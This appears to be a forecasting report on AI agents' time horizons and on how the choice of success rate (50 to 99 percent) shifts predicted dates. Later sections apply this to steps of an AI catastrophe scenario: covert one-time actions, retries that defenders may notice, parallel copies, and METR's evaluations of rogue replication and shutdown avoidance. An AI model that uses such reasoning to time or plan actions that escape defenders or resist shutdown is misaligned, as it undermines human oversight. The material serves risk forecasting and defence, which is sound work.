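The delay formula gives a date for any success rate, but the evidence for a 99 percent date is much weaker than for an 80 percent date. A few dozen tasks of similar length are enough to tell a 50 percent success rate from an 80 percent one, but not 98 percent from 99. Suppose an agent attempts 50 ten-minute tasks and always fails one because it misreads the instructions. Its measured success rate is 98 percent, but nobody knows whether the next 50 tasks would include another like it.

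Above an 80 percent success rate, a horizon depends mostly on the formula the analyst chose for the curve. Formulas that give similar horizons at 50 percent can give very different ones at 99 percent.

### Two formulas for one agent

On METR's logistic curve, each halving of task length divides the odds of failure by the same factor, which is 1.8 at the average slope of 0.6. The main alternative starts from the hazard rate, the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed yet. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent is as likely to fail in the tenth hour of a task as in the first (these are still hours of human work). An agent that gets through h hours half the time also gets through the next h hours half the time, so

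success probability = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so the 50 percent horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 90 percent of one-hour tasks completes 81 percent of two-hour tasks. Solving for the task length t gives the horizon at success rate p, which is h × log₂(1/p).

The table compares the two formulas. The delays assume that the horizon doubles every four months.

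| Success rate | Logistic, slope 0.6: 50 percent horizon ÷ p horizon | Doublings | Delay | Constant hazard: 50 percent horizon ÷ p horizon | Doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.0 | 2.3 | 9 months | 3.1 | 1.6 | 7 months |
| 90% | 13 | 3.7 | 15 months | 6.6 | 2.7 | 11 months |
| 95% | 30 | 4.9 | 20 months | 14 | 3.8 | 15 months |
| 99% | 200 | 7.7 | 31 months | 69 | 6.1 | 24 months |

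The delays from the two formulas differ by less than three months at 80 percent and by six months at 99 percent. The gap widens because the failure rate on short tasks falls more slowly on the logistic curve. When a short task becomes half as long, a constant hazard rate halves the agent's failure rate, while the logistic curve divides it by only 1.8. This difference is small for one halving but adds up over six or seven. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes another 13 months with a constant hazard rate and 15 on the logistic curve.

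### From a constant hazard rate to a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard rate as an explanation of METR's first results. Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of smaller ones and that failing any of them fails the whole task. This explains why an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one day completes two days' work only 25 percent of the time. It also explains why the 50 and 80 percent horizons grew at the same pace, since halving the hazard rate doubles both.

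Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves overall, with one adjustable number instead of two. He made no formal statistical comparison but called for one. His model requires every agent's 50 percent horizon to be 3.1 times its 80 percent horizon. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about four, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Later agents have fitted ratios of up to ten, which are harder to reconcile with his model.

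Hamilton (2026) tested the idea by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data. Barry also tried this curve, which adds an exponent κ to the half-life formula:

success probability = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard rate stays constant over a task if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. When it falls, an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model and for METR's human baseliners. The strongest models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and the humans had 0.37. Stronger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

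These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote in February 2026 that agents probably do not have a half-life, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model, with a typical value of about 0.6. He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an ordinary fitted κ. Its gap between 50 and 80 percent horizons was unusually wide, which a low κ would explain.

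With κ at 0.6, very reliable performance is much further away. The next table uses an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, roughly the figure reported in the press for the best models of late 2026.

| | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent horizon | 13 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| 90 percent horizon | 6 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
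| 99 percent horizon | 35 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9 percent horizon | 3.5 minutes | 49 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Delay from 50 to 99 percent | 24 months | 31 months | 41 months |

The logistic and Weibull curves in the table are almost equally steep at the 50 percent point, so results near the middle hardly distinguish them. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic for another seven, with the logistic slightly better across all the models together. The two curves gave nearly the same horizons for success rates between 20 and 80 percent, but very different ones outside that range. On these fits, Ord puts the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon at one twentieth of the logistic's, compared with one sixth in the table. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at the current pace. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he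 finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

Pranay Mahendrakar claims in the subtitle of an October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*, that the 50 percent trend barely depends on which of three accounts is right, while every high-reliability forecast does depend on it. The accounts are a constant hazard rate, an agent that gets worse step by step, and the logistic curve. The calculations above are consistent with the claim. All three curves in the table have the same 50 percent horizon by construction, so a trend in that horizon gives no reason to prefer one.

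### What happens during a task

Hamilton and Ord took κ to describe what happens to an agent as it works through a task. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve can't show this, because each point on it is a different task. Some tasks are harder per hour than others. Among long tasks, an agent succeeds mostly on the easier ones, so the average success rate falls more slowly with length than it would if all tasks were equally hard per hour. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

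In the following made-up example, the agent's hazard rate is constant within each task. The agent's half-life is one hour on the harder half of the tasks and 16 hours on the easier half. The last column gives the half-life an analyst would infer from the average alone.

| Task length | Harder half | Easier half | All tasks | Inferred half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 99% | 92% | 2.0 hours |
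| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 2.2 hours |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 3.5 hours |
| 16 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% | 8.0 hours |

The inferred half-life quadruples, as if the agent became more dependable the longer it worked, although its hazard rate never changes during any task.

Zhao shows that any logistic curve whose 50 percent horizon is at least four times its 80 percent horizon could come from constant hazard rates that differ between tasks, or from hazard rates that rise during every task. Most of the curves METR has fitted meet this condition. Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard rate on each task and fitted a Weibull curve to its average results. The fitted κ was 0.53, close to the values that had persuaded Ord.

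Running the same task more than once provides the missing information. If the hazard rate is constant, passing a one-hour task twice in a row is as likely as passing a two-hour task of the same kind once. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks. The agent in the example passes both attempts at a four-hour task 36 percent of the time, and it also passes 36 percent of eight-hour tasks. If the hazard rate rises during a task, two passes are as likely as one pass on a task less than twice as long, or more than twice as long if the rate falls. When κ describes single tasks, the curve for two passes is the ordinary curve shifted by 1/κ doublings of task length.

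An agent's repeated attempts at the same task give the same result far more often than they would if every task were equally hard. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, where GPT-4o completed 61 percent of retail tasks on one attempt and 25 percent on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61 percent on every task, it would have completed only 2 percent on all eight.

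Zhao measured the shift in METR's public records, which contain 41,629 runs on the original suite and 24,008 on the enlarged one. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. For GPT-5 on the enlarged suite, the shift was 0.46 doublings, with a 95 percent interval from 0.27 to 0.76, which points to a rising hazard rate. On the original suite, the intervals for all five leading models were below one doubling. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, to rule out technical failures shared by runs that started together.

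The result is weaker on the enlarged suite. The intervals for nine of its ten leading models were below one doubling, but none were when Zhao used only the tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, which may be false. Zhao says that the assumptions can't be verified with METR's data, and reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation.

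A shift of less than one doubling has two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because their errors accumulate. Or a task that takes people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI agent, even if nothing changes while the agent works. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths, but METR's suite has each task at only one length.

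Some experiments do control the length. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine AI models artificial tasks with a set number of dependent steps, such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. A constant chance of failure per step described the overall results better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last, and agents rarely recovered after an error. The hazard rate therefore rose during these runs, but most of the models were old or small by late-2026 standards, and none of the tasks resembled METR's.

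Whether the hazard rate rises or falls affects how long a forecaster should expect to wait for reliability on a particular task. If better agents find every task easier in the same proportion, success on a given task rises from 50 to 99 percent in 6.1/κ doublings, where κ again describes single tasks. With Zhao's estimate for GPT-5, that is 2.8 doublings, or 11 months at a four-month doubling time. For a task about which the forecaster knows only the length, the logistic curve gives 31 months. This wait is longer because the task may be one of the hard ones. Once agents succeed half the time at a specific task, reliable success could follow fairly soon, provided that Zhao's assumptions hold and agents don't also fail at a steady rate through carelessness.

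### Reliability ceilings

All of these formulas let the success rate approach 100 percent as tasks get shorter. Real agents may instead fail a few tasks at every length, even easy ones. Success on short tasks would then level off at a ceiling, and an agent would have no horizon for success rates above it. Barry's capped logistic curve set this ceiling at 99.5 percent.

The next table gives the delay after the 50 percent date when the logistic curve is multiplied by a ceiling. The calculation assumes that the ceiling stays the same as horizons grow, and it uses a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months.

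| Ceiling | 80 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 15 months | 20 months | 31 months |
| 99.5% | 9 months | 15 months | 20 months | 35 months |
| 98% | 10 months | 16 months | 23 months | never |
| 95% | 10 months | 19 months | never | never |

If success rates cannot rise above 98 percent, the 80 percent date comes only about two weeks later, so measured 80 percent horizons would show almost no sign of this limit. But models would never reach 99 percent success, however long the trend in horizons continued.

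It is uncertain whether such a ceiling exists. Hamilton thinks that even the best systems have a floor of random error, and that the logistic curve hides it by forcing the failure rate on easy tasks towards zero. Mittal found that accuracy per step rose with model size but stayed below 100 percent on every non-trivial task. In 21 percent of the runs, the model at some point wrote output that could not be read as a valid action. This kind of mistake can happen on a task of any difficulty, although it was more common on longer tasks in these experiments.

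A faulty task can also look like a limit on agents' ability. If a grading program rejects correct answers on one task in a hundred, no agent will score above 99 percent, however good it is.

A ceiling may also be temporary. An agent that fails 2 percent of trivial tasks can't reach 99 percent, but its successor might fail only half a percent. The date for 99 percent success would then come only once horizons had grown long enough and failures on trivial tasks had become rare enough. METR's chart tracks only the horizons. Software around the model could also remove some failures without the model itself improving, for example by rejecting invalid output and asking again.

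### What data would settle it

The easiest test is to give agents many short tasks. On a thousand two-minute tasks, the Weibull curve predicts about ten failures for the agent with a 40-hour horizon, the logistic curve two, and the constant hazard rate fewer than one. If the success rate had a ceiling of 98 percent, there would be at least 20 failures. The tasks must all be different, because repeating one task mostly gives the same result. For failure rates around one in 10,000, Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

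Reviewers would then have to read the failed runs to separate agents' mistakes from faulty tasks. Repeating the test on each new generation of models would show whether the failure rate keeps falling or levels off. If it fell steadily, a forecaster could extend the trend to a date for 99 percent success, but if it leveled off at 1 percent or more, there would be no such date.

Short tasks can't show how reliable agents are on long ones, since the two may differ in kind. Evaluators need tasks of many lengths, with several runs of each. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-source models this way on 396 tasks, with three attempts at each. The tasks were split equally between four ranges of human time, from under five minutes to over two hours. On software tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 in the shortest range to 0.44 in the longest, while on document processing it only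 fell from 0.74 to 0.71. Reliability on one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to reliability on another. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* likewise finds that the same agent's reliability differs substantially between benchmarks, and recommends running identical tasks repeatedly and varying the wording of users' requests. But even Khanal and colleagues' test is too small to confirm 99 percent reliability, because each range has only 99 tasks and a single failure lowers the score by a full percentage point.

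Zhao proposes using nested tasks, where a one-hour task is the first part of a four-hour task, to test whether the hazard rate changes during a task. Agents would attempt each version several times. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent that has completed the first hour correctly should be as likely to complete the next hour as it was to complete the first. Experimenters could also insert errors partway through and see whether the agent recovers.

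Directly confirming the curve is impractical for the longest tasks. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails fewer than 1 percent of week-long tasks, evaluators would need to see it complete about 300 different tasks without a failure. Timing one person on each task would take 12,000 hours, almost five times the human working time used for METR's first paper.

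## Which success rate does a scenario step require?

Few steps in an AI catastrophe scenario need 99 percent success, and some need only about 20 percent. A scenario step is one task that an AI system must complete for the catastrophe to go forward, such as a research project or a one-time action whose failure would alert defenders. A step's length and the success rate it needs together determine which date on the trend applies.

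The forecaster starts by choosing P, the chance that the step succeeds in the end, counting any second and third tries. P is 50 percent for someone who wants to know when the step becomes more likely than not to succeed, and perhaps 90 percent for someone who wants to know when it becomes dependable. Horizon curves describe a single attempt, so the forecaster has to convert P into p, the success rate on one attempt. The conversion depends on five questions:

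- Can the AI system try again after a failure?
- Can anyone tell a success from a failure?
- Does a failure end the attempt for good?
- Do many copies try at once?
- Can people finish work that the AI system leaves incomplete?

The log-odds of p divided by the slope of the curve gives the number of doublings between the 50 percent date and the date for p. If p is below 50 percent, its log-odds are negative and that date comes earlier. The shifts below use METR's average slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months.

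### Steps that allow retries

Suppose an agent makes k attempts, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened on the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to 1 − P and solving gives the success rate that each attempt needs:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)

For a 90 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, each attempt can fail 79.4 percent of the time (the tenth root of 0.1), so it needs to succeed only 21 percent of the time. Agents reach that rate 2.3 doublings, or nine months, before the 50 percent date. They reach 90 percent on a single attempt 3.7 doublings, or 15 months, after it. Nine extra attempts bring the date forward by about two years.

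| Attempts allowed | Success needed on each, for 90 percent overall | Distance from the 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 15 months after |
| 2 | 68% | 5 months after |
| 3 | 54% | 1 month after |
| 10 | 21% | 9 months before |
| 100 | 2.3% | 25 months before |

With three independent tries, a step that needs 90 percent success overall needs only about 54 percent per try, so its date is almost the same as the 50 percent horizon's. Even ten tries are often affordable, since Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would charge for the same task, though failed runs may cost more.

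The last row depends on the lower tail of the curve, which is as uncertain as the upper one. If the hazard rate is constant, success rates on long tasks fall much faster than the logistic curve predicts. Ten attempts then put the date 1.2 doublings before the 50 percent date, and a hundred attempts put it only 2.4 doublings before. The gain from a hundred attempts shrinks from 25 months to ten.

### When some failures are final

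Retries help much less if a failure can end the whole effort. Defenders might notice the failure, or it might use up something irreplaceable. The actor might also mistake a failed attempt for a success and go ahead with it.

Let d be the share of failures that are final in one of these ways, and suppose the actor keeps trying until it either succeeds or suffers a final failure. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and ends the effort with probability d(1 − p). Otherwise the actor tries again. The overall chance of success is

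P = p / (p + d(1 − p))

In terms of odds, this becomes very simple:

odds of success needed on each attempt = d × overall odds of success

A 90 percent overall chance of completing a scenario step corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If every failure is final, each attempt also needs a 90 percent chance of success. If only one failure in ten is final and the rest can be retried, each attempt needs odds of 0.9 to 1, or a chance of about 47 percent.

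| Share of failures that are final | Success needed on each attempt, for 90 percent overall | Distance from the 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 15 months after |
| Half | 82% | 10 months after |
| One in ten | 47% | 1 month before |
| One in a hundred | 8% | 16 months before |

Each tenfold drop in d, the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt, brings the date forward by 3.8 doublings, or about 15 months. A forecaster's guess at d therefore matters as much as the choice between a 50 and a 90 percent threshold.

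Wrong results that pass a check matter most when the success rate is low, because more failures could then pass. With a perfect check, ten attempts at a 21 percent success rate give a 90 percent chance of ending up with a correct result. If the check accepts one in twenty wrong results, that chance falls to 79 percent. With a hundred attempts at 2.3 percent each, the same flawed check cuts the chance from 90 to 32 percent, because most of the results it accepts are wrong.

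AI agents are not good at checking their own work without outside feedback. Kwa and colleagues found that every model they tested often struggled to judge whether a solution was correct without tests or a scoring script. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when each probe was costly.

Research steps vary in how easy they are to retry. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents tried to rediscover published findings by running their own experiments, with three runs per task. Scores differed a lot between runs of the same task, which suggests that another try could often do better. But many errors came in drawing conclusions, so someone with three conflicting reports might not know which to believe. Retrying is much easier when a project aims to beat a measurable score.

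Irreversible steps may also be harder than other steps of the same length. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. Two of these are whether an early mistake can permanently lower the score and whether the agent would find it difficult to return to the starting state. On average, each extra feature was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. If these two features have average effects, an agent with a 50 percent success rate would drop to about 34 percent on a task with both. Returning to 50 percent would take 1.1 doublings of the time horizon, or four to five months, and a higher threshold would add to that.

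Running many copies at once helps when one success is enough and failures are harmless, because each copy is another attempt. But if any failure alerts defenders, each copy is another chance to be caught, and an actor would do better with a single copy. For a 90 percent chance that none of ten copies fails, each must succeed 99 percent of the time, a rate the trend reaches 30 months after it reaches 50 percent.

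### Steps that depend on each other

A scenario often lists several tasks that must all succeed. If there are n of them and each succeeds independently with probability p, they all succeed with probability p^n, so each needs

p = P^(1/n)

To have an even chance of completing ten steps, an agent must succeed at each one 93 percent of the time. Agents reach that rate on a short step 4.4 doublings, or about 18 months, after they reach 50 percent on it. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on software engineering with AI agents, gives a similar example, in which a 95 percent success rate per step means a 36 percent chance of completing 20 steps.

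The forecaster could instead treat the ten steps as one task ten times as long. The 50 percent horizon takes log₂ 10, or 3.3, doublings to grow tenfold, so this date comes 13 months after the 50 percent date for the short steps. The two methods give dates more than four months apart for the same work.

The gap comes from the logistic curve. With a slope of 0.6, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks completes 88 percent of one-hour tasks. Its chance of completing ten one-hour tasks in a row is then 0.88^10, or 28 percent, although the curve gives 50 percent for a single ten-hour task. The gap is smaller at a higher threshold. For 90 percent success on the whole task, the two methods differ by 0.6 doublings, or a little over two months.

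The two methods agree if the hazard rate is constant. Under the half-life formula, 2^(−t/h), ten consecutive steps of length t all succeed with probability 2^(−10t/h), which is also the success rate on a single task ten times as long. No other smooth curve gives this agreement for every way of dividing a task into steps.

Which date to use depends on how alike the steps are. Suppose, as Zhao's argument allows, that the hazard rate is constant within each task and the curve is shallow only because some kinds of task are harder per hour than others. If all ten steps are of the same kind, they share one hazard rate, so the project behaves like one long task and the long-task date is exactly right. The ten-step date is right if the steps come from unrelated fields, because the difficulty of one step then doesn't predict the difficulty of the next. Most projects probably lie between these two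 cases.

Correlation between errors, by itself, raises the chance that all n steps succeed above p^n, although Alenezi calls p^n an upper bound in practice because errors are often correlated and can cascade. If the same 7 percent of projects went wrong at every step, ten steps would succeed 93 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. The formula is too optimistic only if later steps are harder in sequence than alone, for example because a check missed a flaw in an earlier result, or because agents work less accurately late in a run, as they did in Mittal's artificial tasks.

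Khanal and colleagues compared p^n with the results of their 396-task test. Qwen3 30B, a mid-sized open model, completed 76 percent of tasks that take people up to five minutes. Assuming that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes have about four times as many steps, the formula predicts that it would complete 33 percent of them, but it completed 22 percent. They conclude that reliability falls faster than independent errors would explain. But this result depends on the assumed number of steps. DeepSeek V3, one of their strongest models, completed 93 percent of the shortest tasks and 80 percent of those that take people two hours or more. The longer tasks take people at least 24 times as long, so if the number of steps grew in proportion to human time, the formula would predict at most 17 percent.

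The required rate also depends on what counts as a step, and an error that the agent notices and repairs shouldn't count as a failed one. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents research problems with a published baseline to beat. On two of those problems, 84 to 87 percent of the agent's tool calls ran without an error. If every failed call had ended the run, only about one run in 16 would have got through 20 calls, even at 87 percent.

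Checks between steps help for the same reason. If an actor can recognise a failed step and attempt each step up to three times, a 50 percent chance of completing all ten steps requires only 59 percent success on each attempt, compared with 93 percent without retries. The trend then reaches the required rate two or three months after it reaches 50 percent on the short steps, instead of 18 months after.

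### Steps that people can finish

When people take over part of the work, the agent's task becomes shorter. If they do half of the hours, the 50 percent date comes one doubling, or four months, earlier. If they do nine tenths, it comes 3.3 doublings earlier. This assumes that the work splits cleanly and that willing people with the right skills exist. A scenario about an AI system acting on its own may rule this out.

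AI models often finish only part of a task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested models on 108 long computer tasks. The models whose behaviour it analysed completed between 4.6 and 14 percent of the tasks and made partial progress on another 50 to 68 percent. The median score on runs with any progress was 0.44 out of 1. If that score tracks effort, a person taking over would typically have had more than half of the task left to do. Each model ran each task only once.

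Finishing someone else's work can also take longer than you would expect from the share that remains. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR warns that an AI system that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour.

### Are repeated attempts independent?

The figures for retries assume that every attempt has the same chance of success as the first. In practice, a failed first attempt is a sign that the task may be one of the hard ones. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on using a fixed budget of attempts well, gives the formula for tasks that each have their own success rate p:

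success within k attempts = 1 − the average of (1 − p)^k over all tasks

The more success rates differ between tasks, the less retries help. On two-hour tasks, GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes half of its attempts on the mixed third, its overall success rate on one attempt is 50 percent. Ten attempts raise that to 67 percent, and a thousand attempts raise it no further. If it instead had an independent 50 percent chance on each attempt at every task, ten attempts would give 99.9 percent.

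The next table compares four ways in which tasks could average 50 percent on one attempt.

| Success rates across tasks | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 100 attempts | Attempts needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 99.9% | almost 100% | 4 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 91% | 99% | 9 |
| Clustered near 0 and 100% | 82% | 94% | 32 |
| A third always, a third never, a third at 50% | 67% | 67% | no number is enough |

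(The third row uses the arcsine distribution, which has most of its weight near the two ends.)

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the pattern in the middle rows. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. The average over many problems shrinks much more slowly, because the hardest problems soon account for most of the remaining failures. The paper proves that this average follows a power law, k^(−b), if and only if the distribution of success rates across problems also follows a power law near zero, with exponent b − 1. Doubling the attempts roughly halves the failures in the second row, where b is 1, but halving them in the third row, where b is one half, takes four times as many attempts.

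Real success rates differ between tasks at least this much in some tests. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions of the agent then made eight more runs at each of those 83 tasks and solved seven of them, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs. In a larger set of 263 tasks, with 6 to 31 runs at each, 41 percent were solved at least once by some version. The unmodified agent succeeded in about 20 percent of its runs, and independent attempts at that rate on every task would have solved at least 74 percent of them.

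"Never" in these tests means never in a handful of runs. According to the same paper, an agent with a 10 percent chance of solving a task will still fail it eight times in a row 43 percent of the time. GPT-5 may therefore be able to solve some of the tasks it always failed if given a hundred attempts, though others may be out of reach. Kwa and colleagues asked models to add simple comments to ten files in METR's own code, which takes the code's maintainers under five minutes. The models failed all 30 runs.

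Switching to a different model helps somewhat, but models tend to fail the same tasks. In *ClawBench* (2026), eight models attempted 153 everyday online tasks and succeeded 17.6 percent of the time on average. If their failures were unrelated, all eight would have failed together on at most 21 percent of the tasks. They did so on 44 percent, and no task was passed by all eight. On METR's original tasks, the correlation between models in which tasks they complete averaged about 0.73. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the interviewer remarked that models since GPT-4 look more alike in this respect than earlier ones. Rein, a co-author of METR's paper, did not know why and thought it might come from differences in the software around the models.

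Rein also mentions that in many of these software setups the model proposes several actions, reviews them and picks the best. Published success rates therefore already include some of the benefit of trying more than once, at least for single actions.

The made-up agent used earlier to separate typical from marginal success gives a rough estimate of how correlation changes the threshold. It faces an even mix of easy, average and hard tasks at every length. To have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at a task, it needs an average single-attempt success rate of 56 percent, rather than the 21 percent that would be enough if attempts were independent. On METR's average slope, the 56 percent date comes one or two months after the 50 percent date, while the 21 percent date comes nine months before it. GPT-5's actual results were more divided than this agent's, so the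 true threshold for a particular step could be even higher.

Attempts are largely independent again if the actor can choose a different task each time. If GPT-5 tried ten different two-hour tasks, each with a 50 percent chance of success, it would complete at least one 99.9 percent of the time. A scenario can therefore use the 21 percent threshold if it needs any one of many research projects to work, but not if it needs one particular project to work.

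When several steps must all succeed, correlation between them makes overall success more likely. On τ-bench, for example, GPT-4o passed all eight attempts far more often than it would have if the attempts had been independent. The same applies to copies of one model acting at once, since a task that is easy for one copy is probably easy for the others. The 99 percent threshold for ten copies is therefore too strict.

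### Do dangerous steps need high reliability?

Some people argue that low success rates are enough for the steps that matter most. A system that makes a scientific breakthrough in a small share of attempts could already be transformative, and raising that share would add comparatively little. Kwa and colleagues warn that AI systems able to complete month-long tasks with 50 percent success could transform society and could also cause catastrophic harm.

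In *ResearchGym*, one full run out of 15 beat the strongest baseline on the main part of the problem. At that rate, 34 independent projects would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. But one success in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 32 percent. The argument for accepting a low success rate is strongest where only one of many projects needs to succeed and an outside score shows which one did.

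Against this, METR's note holds that some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is difficult are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. On the logistic curve, the 98 percent date comes 26 months after the 50 percent date. A covert or irreversible step resembles these tasks, because a failure can't be undone and may expose the whole plan.

An employer can keep using people until an AI system is reliable enough, but an AI system or a human group planning something harmful may not be able to wait, because defenders may improve or the developer may replace the model. The actor could attempt a one-time action with a 50 percent chance of success, so a covert step requires 90 percent reliability only if the actor refuses to act at lower odds, which depends mostly on the actor's patience.

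If several actors could take the same step, one of the least patient would probably try first, at a fairly low success rate. A failed attempt would alert defenders and make later attempts harder. Actors may also misjudge their own chances. Kwa and colleagues noted that models were poor at understanding their own limits, and half of the failed runs they examined from OpenAI's o1 ended because the model gave up or submitted its work too early. Those models are now old, but a newer model that was overconfident would also attempt the step before it was ready.

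Someone preparing defences should therefore use a lower threshold than someone predicting when a careful actor would move. A single attempt reaches a 10 percent chance of success 15 months before it reaches 50 percent, and a 90 percent chance 15 months after. For a one-time step, switching from the 10 percent threshold to the 90 percent threshold moves the date by two and a half years, several times more than the uncertainty in the horizon ratio does.

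### Thresholds for common types of step

The table applies these rules and gives dates relative to the 50 percent date for a task as long as the step or, for chains, for one short step. Dates for thresholds of 90 percent and above depend on the upper tail of the logistic curve. If the hazard rate is constant instead, the ten-step chain comes 13 months after the 50 percent date rather than 18.

| Type of step | Overall chance wanted | Success needed on each attempt | Doublings from the 50 percent date | Months from the 50 percent date |
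|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time action, earliest date that should worry defenders | 10% | 10% | 3.7 before | 15 before |
| Any one of ten different research projects, with checkable results | 90% | 21% | 2.3 before | 9 before |
| One project, one attempt, people do half the work | 50% | 50%, on a task half as long | 1.0 before | 4 before |
| Repeated attempts, defenders notice one failure in ten | 90% | 47% | 0.2 before | 1 before |
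| One-time action, actor accepts even odds | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| One particular project, ten checkable attempts, tasks vary in difficulty | 90% | 56% | 0.4 after | 2 after |
| Ten unlike steps in a row, three checkable attempts at each | 50% | 59% | 0.6 after | 3 after |
| One-time action whose failure alerts defenders, careful actor | 90% | 90% | 3.7 after | 15 after |
| Ten unlike steps in a row, one attempt at each | 50% | 93% | 4.4 after | 18 after |
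| Ten independent copies act at once, any failure alerts defenders | 90% | 99% | 7.6 after | 30 after |

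## Which thresholds have published forecasts and evaluations used?

Published forecasts and evaluations mostly use 50 or 80 percent, the two success rates at which METR reports horizons. The choice usually reflects what METR can measure rather than what a scenario's steps require. The conversions between the two rates here are this report's calculations, not the forecasters' figures, and assume that the 50 percent horizon is five times the 80 percent horizon. If horizons double every four months, they reach a given length at 80 percent success about nine months later than at 50 percent.

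### METR's choice of 50 percent

Kwa and colleagues defined the horizon for any success rate but used 50 percent for their headline result. On AXRP, Rein also left the rate open, describing the horizon as the length of task that models are 50 percent likely, "or some percent likely", to complete. The choice of 50 percent follows item response theory, which defines a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of success. Kwa and colleagues calculated 80 percent horizons only to check whether choosing 50 percent had affected the long-run trend, and found that it had not.

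METR's other reasons are mostly arguments against higher success rates. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure a 95 percent horizon with confidence. According to METR's page of current measurements, a 99 percent horizon would need many very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. In a January 2026 note, METR asks for about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task length, with almost none of them faulty. Even at 80 percent, the error margins can be wider than at 50 percent, as they were for GPT-5.

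These are good reasons if the aim is to measure the pace of progress. The January note says the paper's most important numbers were the slope of the trend and the date it reaches one month, not any particular model's horizon. The trends at 50 and 80 percent have similar slopes, so either can be used to measure the pace, but they reach one month at different times. Kwa and colleagues' range for month-long tasks, mid-2028 to mid-2031, is for 50 percent success. With their doubling time of 207 days, the range for 80 percent success would be roughly autumn 2029 to autumn 2032. The note also warns that a 50 percent horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks.

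### The level of concern in METR's safety evaluations

METR also uses horizons to judge whether AI models are close to dangerous. Its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers two developments that could lead to an AI takeover. In one, AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise cause a rapid intelligence explosion. In the other, called rogue replication, AI systems acquire and keep resources and avoid shutdown without human help.

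METR's earlier report on GPT-5 covered only "incremental" development, meaning an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, which was a little over half a doubling of METR's 50 percent horizon. The later report covers six months of progress. METR resampled its data many times and calculated a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from each sample. It started the trend 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model by then, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

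This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes at 50 percent success by April 2026. METR judged that most extrapolations of its data would stay below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon was too low for catastrophic risk through either route. The report does not say how far above 20 hours the level of concern is.

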